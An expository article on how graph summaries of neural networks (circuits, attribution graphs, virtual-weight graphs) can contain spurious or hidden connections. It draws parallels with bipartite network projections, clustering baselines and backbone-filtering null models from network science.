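# Spurious and hidden connections in graph summaries of neural networks

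## Neural computation as a graph, and what makes a connection wrong

A graph summary of a neural network is a diagram of some of the network's parts and the connections between them, which researchers draw to explain how the network arrives at an output. Such a diagram can predict every output correctly and still have the connections wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, a paper at the 2026 ICML conference on machine learning, gives a small example: a hand-built network works out (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d) in two steps, but the graph that a popular tool produces for it runs straight from the inputs to the answer and skips the two XOR results on which the answer depends. (XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.)

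### Layers, attention and the residual stream

A neural network is a calculation that turns one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function, such as the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input. The numbers the network computes for a particular input are its activations.

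Most of the networks in this literature are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Two sorts of component read from this stream and write to it. An attention head moves information between tokens: it compares a "query" from the current position with a "key" from each earlier one, and copies over a "value" mostly from the positions that match. A multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time. Leaving out a rescaling step, and writing $x_{i-1}$ for the stream that enters layer $i$, $h$ for the layer's heads and $f_i$ for its MLP, *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (2026) gives the arithmetic as

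$$x_i^{mid} = x_{i-1} + \sum_h h(x_{i-1}), \qquad x_i = x_i^{mid} + f_i(x_i^{mid}).$$

Components only add to the stream, so the input to each component is the sum of the outputs of all the components before it, plus the original tokens. A transformer drawn as a graph therefore has an edge from every component to every later one. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model that is still a standard test case, has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. Counting the query, key and value inputs of each head separately, there are 31,320 edges into heads, 1,014 into MLPs and 157 into the output, for a total of 32,491 (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024, *Have Faith in Faithfulness*). Researchers cut the graph down because it is too large to read and most of it hardly matters for any one task.

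### Features and shared dimensions

Heads and MLPs each do many unrelated jobs, and so do the individual neurons inside them. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in the space of activations, often with a meaning a person can name, such as "this text is about basketball". A stream of 256 numbers has room for only 256 directions at right angles to one another, but a language model represents far more features than that, so many of them are at other angles. Researchers call this superposition. It works fairly well because only a few features are active at once.

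When a network represents more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions overlap. For example, three unit vectors spread evenly in a plane are 120 degrees apart, and each has a dot product of −1/2 with the other two. A value written along one of them therefore also adds −1/2 of that value to what the network reads along each of the others. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) trained a toy network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions. The network had many interference weights, which are connections between features that are really present in the arithmetic but don't help the network's performance, or harm it.

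### Three kinds of graph

In a circuit of model components, the nodes are heads and MLPs. An edge from one node to another means that the first node's output forms part of the second's input, and that this matters for some narrow task. In the best-known example, the task is to finish sentences in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives a bottle of milk to someone, where the right continuation is "Mary". In 2023, Wang and colleagues traced GPT-2 small's ability to do this to 26 of its 144 heads. To test an edge, Hanna and colleagues run the model on such a sentence but feed the receiving component what the sending component produces on a similar sentence with a different third name. They keep the edge if this changes the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by more than a set threshold.

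An attribution graph covers one prompt. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, swapped a model's MLPs for a transcoder, a trained substitute that predicts an MLP's output from its input by way of a small number of active features. They then drew the graph of this replacement model, and several other groups have since built their own versions of the method, according to Neuronpedia. The nodes are the features active at each token, the input tokens, the candidate output tokens, and "error" nodes that stand for whatever the transcoder fails to reproduce. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ has the weight

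$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activity of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly its output feeds the target's input. The incoming edges of a feature add up to its total input. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", for instance, edges run from features for the word "Digital" to features that promote an initial D, and from there to the output. Each edge is a direct contribution on this prompt, with the attention pattern fixed at what it was. Influence that passes through a further feature shows up as a path of two edges.

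A graph of weights doesn't depend on a prompt, and researchers hope it holds for every input. Its nodes are again features or tokens, and each edge is a virtual weight, the dot product between the direction one node writes and the direction another reads. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, expanded a one-layer transformer in this way. Its 2.9 million parameters became 331 million virtual weights, because every pair of nodes had its own weight. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to any output token is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead train models in which most weights are zero, so that each neuron has few connections. This sparsity makes the models less capable.

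### Spurious edges, hidden edges and what an edge stands for

A spurious edge is an edge in the summary that matches no connection the network uses, given what edges mean in that graph. A hidden edge is a connection that the network uses but the summary omits or merges into another. Ameisen and colleagues found a case of merging with the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:". One type of transcoder gave a graph in which features for Copenhagen and Denmark activate each other back and forth across layers. Another type merged the repeated steps into single early features, so its graph did not show the back-and-forth.

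The first definition depends heavily on its clause about the sense of an edge. In a chain of three nodes, A to B to C, with B = 2A and C = 3B, raising A by one raises C by six. This is the total effect of A on C, which includes every route from A to C. The direct effect is the change in C when A changes and B is held fixed, which here is zero. An edge from A to C is therefore correct in a graph of total effects and spurious in a graph of direct effects. If the last rule is instead C = 3B − 6A, the direct effect of A on C is −6, but the two routes cancel and the total effect is zero. An edge from A to C then belongs in the graph of direct effects but not in the graph of total effects.

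A connection can also be spurious because the inputs that would use it never occur. Suppose B responds only when A exceeds 10, and on real text A never exceeds 5. A graph of weights will show a connection from A to B, but A never activates B. Ameisen and colleagues found that features which are never active together can have large virtual weights between them. Such an edge correctly describes the network's arithmetic but is spurious as a description of its behaviour. Which description is more useful depends on the purpose. Olah and colleagues think interference weights can probably be ignored in alignment work, though they are not fully convinced. They also mention a hypothesis that these weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs made to fool a network.

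Published graphs differ in all of this, sometimes with little notice to the reader. *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) switched off 4,065 features one at a time in a model trained on cell data and drew an edge from each to every later feature that shifted enough. This produced 1,393,850 edges, about 343 per feature. The edges are total effects, some measured many layers downstream, so many presumably run through intermediates that a graph of direct effects would show separately. The graphs in *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) are attribution graphs, but their edges include influence that travels through the original model's MLPs. An edge from either paper is not spurious merely because it is missing from a graph of the Ameisen type.

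In a real transformer the total effect does not even split cleanly into a part that goes through a given component and a part that goes around it. There is always a way around, because the residual stream carries earlier information past every component. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, write the total effect of changing the input as

$$TE = PIE + PDE + INT.$$

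The pure indirect effect (PIE) is the change in output when only the component receives the new input. The pure direct effect (PDE) is the change when everything except the component receives it. The interaction (INT) is the total effect minus PIE and PDE. If the output is the product of the component and the rest, and both go from 0 to 1, then neither change alone affects the output and the whole effect is interaction. If the output is the larger of the two, either change alone raises it to 1, so PIE and PDE are both 1 and INT is −1.

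That last arrangement is a backup. When one half is switched off, the other compensates, so testing one component at a time finds no effect. GPT-2 small has heads like this. On the Mary-and-John task, head 2 of layer 10 (counting from zero) adds 0.05 to the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name, but it adds 0.31 once the heads that mainly copy the right name are switched off. Groups of heads also interact. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the gap by about 4.75, while ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68, because the remaining heads push towards the wrong name when the circuit is gone.

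Missed connections were also the more common error in at least one trial. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) reports that when three circuit-finding methods were tried on small synthetic networks with known circuits, missed edges made up between 72% and 81% of each method's mistakes.

### What to put in place of a missing part

Ablation means replacing a component's activity with another value and watching what changes. Zero ablation uses zero, which isn't necessarily a neutral value for the network. If a component outputs roughly 5 on every input, later layers have adapted to the 5, and a sudden zero can break the model even where the component carries no information. Mean ablation uses the component's average, which *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) computes over 20,000 samples, separately for each token position. Resample ablation uses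 the component's value on some other input, usually a matched one. Other options include the constant that least harms the model's performance, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) lists as optimal ablation.

The constant 5 survives mean and resample ablation because the replacement value is also 5. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) points out that these methods delete only the information that varies across the comparison inputs. That keeps the model closer to its normal range and lets researchers set general grammar aside. But if every comparison sentence needs a name in the same place, a connection that carries the information that a name comes next will not appear in the circuit. This omission counts as a hidden edge if the circuit is meant to show how the model finishes the sentence, but not if it is meant to show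 how the model picks Mary over John.

The choice of comparison prompts can determine whether whole groups of nodes appear in the graph. Vaidvanathan and colleagues scored GPT-2 small's heads against comparison prompts with three different names, and head 5 of layer 5 ranked second out of 144. When they used prompts with the two names swapped instead, that head and the three others of its type fell out of the top 26. These heads help detect that a name has occurred before, and the swapped prompts still repeat a name, so the swap changes very little about what the heads detect.

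The effect of an ablation also depends on whether it is applied to a node or an edge. Ablating a node replaces its output for every later component, while ablating an edge replaces it for only one, and the others still receive the original.

### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

Faithfulness, the closeness of a summary to its network, has two meanings in this field. Hanna and colleagues call a circuit faithful if the model still does the task after every edge outside the circuit is ablated, a test that compares outputs. Ameisen and colleagues use "mechanistic faithfulness" to mean that perturbing a feature in the replacement model has the same downstream effects as perturbing it in the original, a test that compares internal computation. On a single prompt, their replacement model reproduces the original's outputs exactly because the error nodes make up any difference, but they say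 this does not guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, which reach the same sorted list by different steps. He uses a network that computes the absolute value of each input separately, as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). A transcoder trained on ordinary data recovers exactly this computation. Olah then repeated one input, with ones in the first three places and zeros elsewhere, in about 5% of the data. The transcoder acquired a feature that fires for that whole input and writes all three outputs together. The outputs stay almost as accurate, but a graph of the transcoder now connects the first input to the second output, which are unrelated in the network. Olah thinks such errors are limited because a transcoder has to match the original after every layer, which constrains it more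 than a substitute that only has to get the final output right.

The XOR network shows how much freedom can remain. Its inputs are +1 or −1. The first layer computes terms such as ReLU(a − b − 1), which is 1 when a is true and b is false and 0 otherwise. The second layer adds the four terms, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU, so the result is positive only if both XORs hold. According to the study's write-up on the forum LessWrong, a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to later layers as well as their own, reproduced both layers perfectly on all 16 possible inputs. It did so with eight features in the first layer and none active in the second. The transcoder works as a lookup table, in which four of the eight features each detect one of the four input combinations that make the expression true and write the answer directly.

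The edge from the inputs to the answer is correct as a total effect. But an edge in an attribution graph stands for a direct effect, so this edge is spurious, and the edges from the XOR results to the answer are hidden. Comparing outputs on those 16 inputs cannot reveal these errors. Cutting the link between the two layers does, because the real network can then no longer compute the answer, while the lookup table's answer never depended on that link.

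One reader of the write-up objected that unfaithfulness only matters if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. The reply was that two multiplication procedures can give the same answer for every pair of numbers and still compute it differently. The reader's view implies that testing a wide enough range of inputs would settle whether a graph is good. If the reply is right, researchers have to intervene on the network's internals to find out, however many inputs they test.

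## How projecting a network creates and hides connections

Network scientists have worked on spurious and hidden edges for much longer than neural network researchers have, because their data often contains no direct record of the ties they want to map. In *Comparing Alternatives to the Fixed Degree Sequence Model for Extracting the Backbone*, Neal, Domagalski and Sagan (2021) give the example of politicians, who are busy and may have reasons to misrepresent their alliances. Looking up which bills they sponsored together is much easier than asking them. Such records form a bipartite network, which has two kinds of node, such as politicians and bills, actors and films, or people and events, and edges only between nodes of different kinds. A bipartite projection turns it into a network of people alone by linking any two who share an event.

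### Shared events as a matrix product

Let $B$ be a table with one row per person and one column per event, where $B_{ik}$ is 1 if person $i$ attended event $k$ and 0 if not. The projection is

$$P = BB^T, \qquad P_{ij} = \sum_k B_{ik}B_{jk},$$

where $B^T$ is $B$ with its rows and columns exchanged. A term in the sum is 1 only if both people attended event $k$, so $P_{ij}$ counts the events they share. The diagonal entry $P_{ii}$ is person $i$'s degree, the number of events that person attended, and researchers usually drop it. An unweighted projection also drops the counts and keeps only whether two people share at least one event.

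If a single event has five participants, $B$ is a column of five ones and $P$ is a five-by-five block of ones. Each participant is linked to the four others, which makes ten links. An event with $d$ participants produces $d(d-1)/2$ links, so a conference with 100 participants produces 4,950, even if most of them never speak to each other. Opsahl (2010), in *Triadic closure in two-mode networks*, contrasts such events with a phone call, which creates one link. A director who joins a company board is linked to every other member at once.

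Projection can greatly increase the number of links in real data. *Basic Notions for the Analysis of Large Affiliation Networks / Bipartite Graphs*, by Latapy, Magnien and Del Vecchio, reports that a file-sharing record with 55.8 million links between users and files gave 10.1 billion links when any two files with a user in common were linked. Linking sentences of the Bible that share a word gave 51.4 million links among 13,587 sentences, more than half of all possible pairs, presumably because of common words like "and". Small events reduce the number of links instead. A record of physics papers with an average of 2.3 authors each went from 45,904 links between authors and papers to 29,552 links between authors, because a paper with two authors yields only one link and a paper with one author yields none.

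### Different records with the same projection

Consider four actors and two possible film histories:

$$B_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\\1\\1\end{pmatrix},\qquad B_2=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1&0&0&0\\1&0&0&1&1&0\\0&1&0&1&0&1\\0&0&1&0&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

Four actors might all appear in one film, or they might make six films, each with a different pair of them. Both histories link every pair exactly once, so their projections are the same. *Bi-clique Communities* (Lehmann, Schwartz and Hansen, 2007) gives this example and adds a third history with the same projection, in which three of the actors share a film and the fourth makes a separate film with each of them. A projection only records pairs, so it cannot show whether three people met together or two at a time. The diagonal of the projection's matrix, which counts each actor's films, would distinguish these histories, because each actor has one film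 in the first and three in the second. However, the diagonal has usually been removed before anyone analyses the network.

Two different tables can have the same projection even when the diagonal is kept. Suppose seven people, numbered 1 to 7, hold seven meetings of three people each, and every pair of people meets exactly once. The meetings could be 124, 235, 346, 457, 156, 267 and 137, or they could be 126, 134, 157, 237, 245, 356 and 467. These schedules have no meeting in common, but each person attends three meetings in both, so the projections onto people are identical. The projections onto meetings are also identical, because each pair of meetings shares exactly one person. Mathematicians call such a pair of tables Gram mates. *Gram mates, sign changes in singular values, and isomorphism* (2023) cites a proof that two large tables drawn at random are very unlikely to be Gram mates.

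A single projection leaves more ambiguity. LaRock and Lambiotte (2025), in *Exploring the non-uniqueness of node co-occurrence matrices of hypergraphs*, wrote a search program that lists every set of groups consistent with a given projection, and one of their small examples has at least six such sets. They also cite research in which processes behave differently on two sets of groups that have the same projection. Wang and Kleinberg (2024), in *From Graphs to Hypergraphs*, trace the loss of information to two common patterns of overlap between groups, and conclude that the original groups cannot be recovered without extra information.

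Projection also hides structure at larger scales. Falconi, Cimini and Villegas (2026), in *Two-mode geometry controls multiscale organization in bipartite systems*, sorted viruses into a hierarchy of groups according to the hosts they infect, once from the full network of viruses and hosts and once from a projection that links viruses with a common host. They compared the two hierarchies at many levels of detail with a score that is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for chance agreement. The score stayed above zero over wide ranges but rarely came close to 1. The projection reduces each two-step path, from virus to host to virus, to a single link, and it keeps the influence of longer paths only indirectly and with the wrong weight. The projection did preserve the hierarchy in a small, simple network, a classic 1930s record of 18 women and the 14 social events they attended.

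### Busy people and heavy links

Counting shared events looks like a remedy for spurious links, since a pair with many events in common should be more likely to know each other. But people who go to many events share many of them by chance. Suppose there are $m$ events, person $i$ attends $d_i$ of them, and person $j$ picks $d_j$ at random. Each of $j$'s events has a chance of $d_i/m$ of being one of $i$'s, so the expected overlap is

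$$E[P_{ij}] = \frac{d_i d_j}{m}.$$

This is the mean of the hypergeometric distribution. Neal and colleagues derive that distribution for the number of shared events when each person's total number of events is fixed and the events are otherwise interchangeable.

Two people who each attend 50 of 100 events will share 25 on average without coordinating, while two who each attend five will share 0.25. If the second pair shares three events, that is strong evidence of a tie, because chance would produce an overlap of three or more only about 6 times in 10,000. A rule that keeps only links with a weight of at least ten shared events would keep the first pair's link and delete the second's, creating both a spurious edge and a hidden edge.

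Large events have a similar effect because they bring together many people who have nothing else in common. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026), which compares the online platforms Moltbook and Reddit, warns that linking communities that share a user can create spurious associations, either through very active users or through very popular communities.

*Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks* (Saracco, Di Clemente and colleagues, 2016) uses world trade data on 146 countries and 1,131 classes of products, with about 13% of the possible links between countries and products present. Two countries with an average number of exports, about 147 each, would share about 19 of them by chance (147 × 147 / 1,131). Linking countries with at least one export in common therefore connected between 93% and 95% of all pairs, too many for the links to show much about which economies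 resemble each other.

### Clustering that comes from the method

Social networks tend to be clustered, meaning that two friends of the same person are often friends with each other. The usual measure, the clustering coefficient, is the share of such pairs that are linked. In a large ordinary random graph, where each link forms independently of the others, the coefficient is close to zero. Network scientists have therefore often read a high value as a sign of a social process, such as people introducing their friends to each other.

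Projection can produce a high clustering coefficient without any social process. Suppose actors join films at random and each appears in $\mu$ films on average. Two co-stars of the same actor are always linked if all three appeared in the same film, and in a large network they are almost never linked otherwise. *Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* gives the resulting clustering coefficient as $1/(\mu+1)$ when the numbers of films per actor and actors per film follow Poisson distributions. With one film per actor on average, half of all pairs of co-stars of the same actor are linked, however large the network is.

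*Random graphs with arbitrary degree distributions and their applications* compares real networks with random ones that have the same numbers of groups (such as boards or films) per person and people per group. For directors of the largest US companies, the random model predicts a clustering coefficient of 0.590, and the real value is 0.588. For film actors, it predicts 0.084, but the real value is 0.199, so more than half of the clustering needs another explanation. The close match for directors doesn't mean that board membership is random, because the model does much worse at predicting how many other boards each board shares a director with. This is apparently because people who sit on many boards tend to sit with others who do.

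Opsahl shuffled a record of 16,726 physicists and their papers 1,000 times, keeping each physicist's number of papers and each paper's number of authors. The projections of the shuffled records had an average clustering coefficient of 0.1236, over 350 times the value for an ordinary random graph of the same size. The real network's coefficient is 0.36, so the baseline accounts for about a third of it. He also devised a measure that ignores triangles created by a single event, such as one paper or one board. It is the fraction of chains of three people, connected through two different events, in which the first and last person also share a third event. For 1,495 Norwegian company directors, the ordinary coefficient of the projection is 0.68 and the new measure is 0.0114. The new value is above the 0.0040 expected by chance, but almost all of the apparent clustering comes from directors who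 sit on the same board.

Benson, Liu and Yin (2020) ran a similar comparison on 11 datasets in *A simple bipartite graph projection model for clustering in networks*, and the table shows five of them. The first pair of columns averages the clustering coefficient over nodes. The second pair calculates it from all pairs of neighbours in the network at once, which gives more weight to nodes with many links.

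| Nodes and what links them | Node average, real | Node average, random | Whole network, real | Whole network, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug classes that describe the same drug | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Goods bought on the same shopping trip | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Physicists who wrote a paper together | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.12 |
| Diseases associated with the same gene | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
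| Tags on the same mathematics question | 0.63 | 0.79 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

Projection explains nearly all of the clustering in the drug-class and shopping networks, but much less of it in the physicist and disease networks. The mathematics tags have a clustering of 0.63, which is high compared with an ordinary random graph but lower than projection would produce by chance.

Different ways of projecting the same data can also produce very different networks. Coscia and Rossi (2019), in *The Impact of Projection and Backboning on Network Topologies*, linked websites that the same people had shared on Twitter before Italy's 2018 election. They combined four ways of weighting the links with three filters, which are rules for removing links that look like noise. With one of the filters, one weighting gave a network with almost complete clustering and another gave almost none. Changing how many links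 to keep made little difference by comparison. Salamanos, Brughmans and Coscia (2026), in *Theory-Driven Network Backbones for Bipartite Projections*, report that there are still no guidelines on how particular weightings and filters interact.

### The same sums in a neural network

None of these measurements concerns a neural network, so only the algebra carries over. The derivations and small numerical cases that follow are deductions from that algebra, not published findings. They show which errors can occur in a graph of a neural network, but not how often they occur.

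In a transformer, the counterpart of the shared event is a dimension of the residual stream. If feature $j$ writes to the stream along the direction $w_j$, and a later feature $i$ reads from it along the direction $r_i$, the virtual weight between them is

$$V_{ij} = r_i \cdot w_j = \sum_{k=1}^{d} r_{ik}w_{jk}, \qquad V = RW^T,$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions and the rows of $R$ and $W$ are the reading and writing directions. This is the formula for $P$ with dimensions in place of events. Most people miss most events, so most entries of $B$ are zero. A feature's direction, however, usually has some component in every dimension, as if everyone attended everything to some degree. The weight between two features is zero only if their directions are exactly perpendicular, which training rarely produces unless researchers force most weights to be zero. Nearly every pair therefore gets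 a virtual weight, which is why the one-layer model described earlier had so many more virtual weights than parameters.

The dot product of two random unit vectors is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$ in size, or about 0.06 in a 256-dimensional stream. If the vectors have lengths $|r_i|$ and $|w_j|$, the typical size is $|r_i||w_j|/\sqrt{d}$. Longer vectors therefore tend to have larger dot products by chance, so a single threshold for all virtual weights will favour them whether or not their connections do anything.

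Training can arrange directions better than chance, but only up to a point. Suppose $n$ features each read and write along the same vector of length 1. Ideally the matrix of dot products, $G = WW^T$, would have ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so that each feature affected only itself. But $G$ has at most $d$ nonzero eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches space along certain directions), and they must add up to $n$, the sum of the diagonal. The squares of all the entries of $G$ add up to the same total as the squares of the eigenvalues, and this total is smallest when the eigenvalues are equal, at $n/d$ each. It is therefore at least $n^2/d$. The diagonal accounts for $n$ of it, and the remaining $n(n-1)$ entries must share the rest, so

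$$\text{mean of } G_{ij}^2 \text{ over } i \neq j \;\ge\; \frac{n-d}{d(n-1)}.$$

With 100 features in 20 dimensions, as in Olah, Turner and Conerly's toy network, the average squared dot product between different features' directions is at least about 0.04, whatever directions are chosen. This corresponds to dot products of about 0.2. Some virtual weights between unrelated features are therefore unavoidable when there are more features than dimensions.

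In the smallest interesting case, three features share two dimensions and the bound is 1/4. The three vectors 120 degrees apart in the earlier example meet it exactly, since their dot products are −1/2, whose square is 1/4. Suppose the network only has to carry three separate numbers through this plane and apply a ReLU to each at the other end. A graph of its virtual weights still connects every feature to both of the others with a weight of −0.5, even though the task requires no connections between different features.

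The −0.5 edges affect the output only on some inputs. If only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the three readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. The ReLU turns the negative readings into zero, so the output is correct and the extra edges have no effect on it. If the first two features are both active at 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each active feature comes out at half its correct value. If all three are active at 1, they cancel out and every reading is zero. The −0.5 edges are therefore spurious as a description of the network's behavior on data where the features never occur together, but on other data they describe a real and harmful influence.

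### Removing a middle node

A projection removes the events and links the people directly, and something similar happens when a graph leaves out an intermediate layer. If the middle units take the values $h = Mx$ and the outputs are $y = Nh$, then $y = NMx$, and the weight of the combined edge from input $a$ to output $c$ is

$$(NM)_{ca} = \sum_b N_{cb}M_{ba}.$$

Each two-step path through a middle unit $b$ adds one term. Suppose five inputs feed one middle unit, which feeds five outputs. The full graph has ten edges, and the graph without the middle unit has 25. All 25 are correct as total effects but spurious as direct effects, because the inputs affect the outputs only through the missing unit.

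Real middle units also apply a nonlinear function, which can make a graph miss connections. The absolute-value network described earlier, ReLU($x$) + ReLU(−$x$), has weights of 1 and −1 into its two middle units and a weight of 1 out of each. A graph that multiplies the weights along each path and adds the products would have a combined weight of $1 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1) = 0$, so it would show no connection between $x$ and the output, even though the output depends only on $x$. A graph drawn for one input shows a weight of +1 if $x$ is positive and −1 if $x$ is negative, but neither of these two single-input graphs alone shows that the network computes an absolute value.

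Graphs of neural networks can lose information in the same way as the actor projection, which gave the same graph for one film with four actors as for six films with two actors each. If $a$ and $b$ can each be 0 or 1, then ReLU($a + b - 1$) is positive only when both are 1, while ReLU($a + b$) is positive when at least one is. The weights are the same, so a graph that shows only weights has the same two edges for both. The graph of the XOR network loses more because it also leaves out the intermediate results.

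### Where the comparison fails

A link in an ordinary projection has no direction, while an edge in a neural network runs from an earlier part to a later one. One weighting that Coscia and Rossi tested does give a pair of nodes a different weight in each direction, but they then average the two. A more important difference is that shared events can only add to a count, so chance pushes every link upwards, whereas the terms of a virtual weight can be positive or negative. Chance therefore scatters virtual weights on both sides of zero, and a small total can result from large terms that cancel. Network scientists also have methods for positive and negative links, such as the one in *Statistically validated projection of bipartite signed networks* (2025), but most of the results above concern plain counts.

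A social projection also discards which event two people shared, which matters. Little is lost by discarding the equivalent information in a neural network, because the individual dimensions of a residual stream usually have no meaning of their own. Rotating the stream, along with every direction that features read and write, changes all the entries of $R$ and $W$ but none of the virtual weights.

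The links also differ in meaning. An attendance record does not contain friendships, so a link in its projection is a guess about something outside the data. A virtual weight is an exact description of the network's arithmetic, but it is uncertain whether the network uses it. Nobody can repeat a party without the host to see whether two guests would still have met, but researchers can rerun a prompt with one feature switched off and the intermediate ones held at their old values, and see whether the later feature changes.

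## Backbone filters and null models from network science

Network scientists can rarely intervene on the people or firms they study, so they test whether each link is stronger than expected by chance. For comparison, they use a null model, a randomised version of the data that keeps some properties of the original and scrambles the rest. A link's p-value is the probability that the null model produces a link at least as strong. A statistical filter keeps the links whose p-values are below a chosen significance level, often 0.05, and these links form the network's backbone.

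### Global thresholds and the disparity filter

The simplest filter has no null model and keeps every link whose weight is above a single threshold. Neal's *Introduction to Backbone* illustrates the problem with ten imaginary airports. A large hub has links of weight 100 to four local airports, a small hub has links of weight 10 to four others, and a link of weight 75 joins the two hubs. The large hub's local airports also have links of weight 10 among themselves, and the small hub's have links of weight 1. A threshold at the average weight, about 28, keeps the large hub's four local links and the link between the hubs, but cuts the small hub off from all its local airports. Lowering the threshold to 9 restores the small hub's links, but also keeps the six minor weight-10 links among the large hub's local airports.

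The disparity filter compares each link with the other links of the same node. Serrano, Boguñá and Vespignani (2009) introduced it in *Extracting the multiscale backbone of complex weighted networks*. Suppose a node has $k$ links and one of them carries a share $p$ of the node's total weight. The null model splits the total at random, by dropping $k-1$ points anywhere on a line of length 1 and taking the $k$ pieces as the shares. The first piece is longer than $p$ only if all $k-1$ points land beyond $p$, and every other piece has the same chance of being that long. Therefore

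$$\text{p-value} = (1-p)^{k-1}.$$

The filter makes this calculation at both ends of a link and keeps the link if it passes at either one. In Neal's example, a local airport near the small hub has four links with a total weight of 13, and its link to the hub accounts for 10 of that. The p-value is $(3/13)^3$, or 0.012, so the filter keeps the link. A link of the same weight between two of the large hub's local airports accounts for only 10 of the total weight of 130 at each end, and is removed because its p-value is 0.79. The nine links in the resulting backbone connect each hub to its own four airports and the hubs to each other.

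The result depends heavily on how many links a node has. A link with 60% of the total weight at a node with two links has a p-value of 0.4, so the filter drops it unless it passes at the node on its other end. At a node with ten links, the same share has a p-value of about 0.0003. To pass at the 0.05 level, a link needs about 95% of the weight at a node with two links, 28% at a node with ten and 3% at a node with 100.

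Serrano and colleagues applied the filter to a year of passenger numbers between 1,078 US airports, which had 11,890 links. At a significance level of $\alpha = 0.05$, it kept 17% of the links, but these carried 83% of the total weight and reached 66% of the airports. A global threshold that kept a similar number of links lost many more airports. This advantage depends on strong links clustering around particular nodes. If weights are assigned to links at random and have a well-defined average, the disparity filter is roughly equivalent to a global threshold of $\ln(1/\alpha)$ times the average weight, or about three times the average at $\alpha = 0.05$.

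A link needs to stand out at only one of its ends. Few of New York's links stand out among all its links, but most of them are the strongest link of some smaller town. The filter therefore tends to produce centralised networks with weak communities, according to the textbook *The Atlas for the Aspiring Network Scientist* (2021). Kirkley (2024) objects that the user still chooses the significance level and so decides how large the backbone will be. The method in his *Fast nonparametric inference of network backbones for weighted graph sparsification* looks for the backbone that gives the shortest description of all the weights. Listing the backbone's links makes the description longer, but describing strong and weak links separately makes it shorter, and the trade-off between the two determines the best size. This removes an arbitrary setting, but a short description of the weights isn't evidence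 that the remaining links are real ties.

These filters have a more basic problem when applied to projections. Neal and colleagues point out that the filters use only the numbers of shared events and ignore other information about the events, such as how many there were and how many people attended each.

### Null models for shared events

The hypergeometric test takes the number of events into account. Its null model fixes how many events each person attends and makes every choice of events equally likely. If there are $m$ events and two people attend $d_i$ and $d_j$ of them, the probability that they share exactly $x$ is

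$$H(x) = \binom{d_i}{x}\binom{m-d_i}{d_j-x} \Big/ \binom{m}{d_j}.$$

The p-value is the sum of $H$ over the observed overlap and every larger one. Suppose two people each attend 40 of 100 events and share 20. The expected overlap is 16, and the chance of sharing 20 or more is 0.073, so the test drops the link. The pair from the earlier example attend five events each and share three. Their p-value is 0.0006, so the test keeps their link, which a raw threshold would delete.

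Researchers can also test for pairs that share unusually few events. *A primer on statistically validated networks* (2019) considers this ability to detect avoided relationships a strength of the method, but the test can only work for people who attend many events. Two people who each attend five of 100 events will share none 77% of the time by chance, so an overlap of zero isn't evidence that they avoid each other.

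The hypergeometric test still ignores the sizes of events. Catalano and Mantegna (2026), in *How null-model constraints affect statistical validation in projected bipartite networks*, derive a correction that holds when few of the possible links are present:

$$E[P_{ij}] \approx \frac{d_i d_j}{m}\left(1 + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu^2}\right),$$

where $\mu$ is the average number of participants per event and $\sigma^2$ is the variance. For example, suppose 50 people each attend 40 of 100 events, and half of the events have 10 participants while the other half have 30. Then $\mu$ is 20 and $\sigma^2$ is 100, so the expected overlap is about 20 rather than 16. A pair that shares 22 events is close to what chance predicts, but the hypergeometric test gives it a p-value of 0.011 and keeps a spurious edge.

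The fixed degree sequence model avoids this error by fixing both sets of totals exactly. In every random table, each person attends as many events as in the real data, and each event has as many participants. There is no known formula for the resulting p-values, so researchers generate random tables, often with the Curveball algorithm:

1. Pick two people at random and set aside the events that both attended.
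2. Pool the events that only one of them attended.
3. Deal the pool back at random, giving each person as many events as they put in.

A trade changes neither person's total, and each pooled event still has exactly one of the two as a participant. After many trades, the table is random but keeps its original totals. Researchers repeat the whole process and count how often the random overlap is at least as large as the real one. Neal and colleagues used 1,000 random tables, and Cimini, Carra and colleagues (2021) used 10,000 in *Meta-validation of bipartite network projections*.

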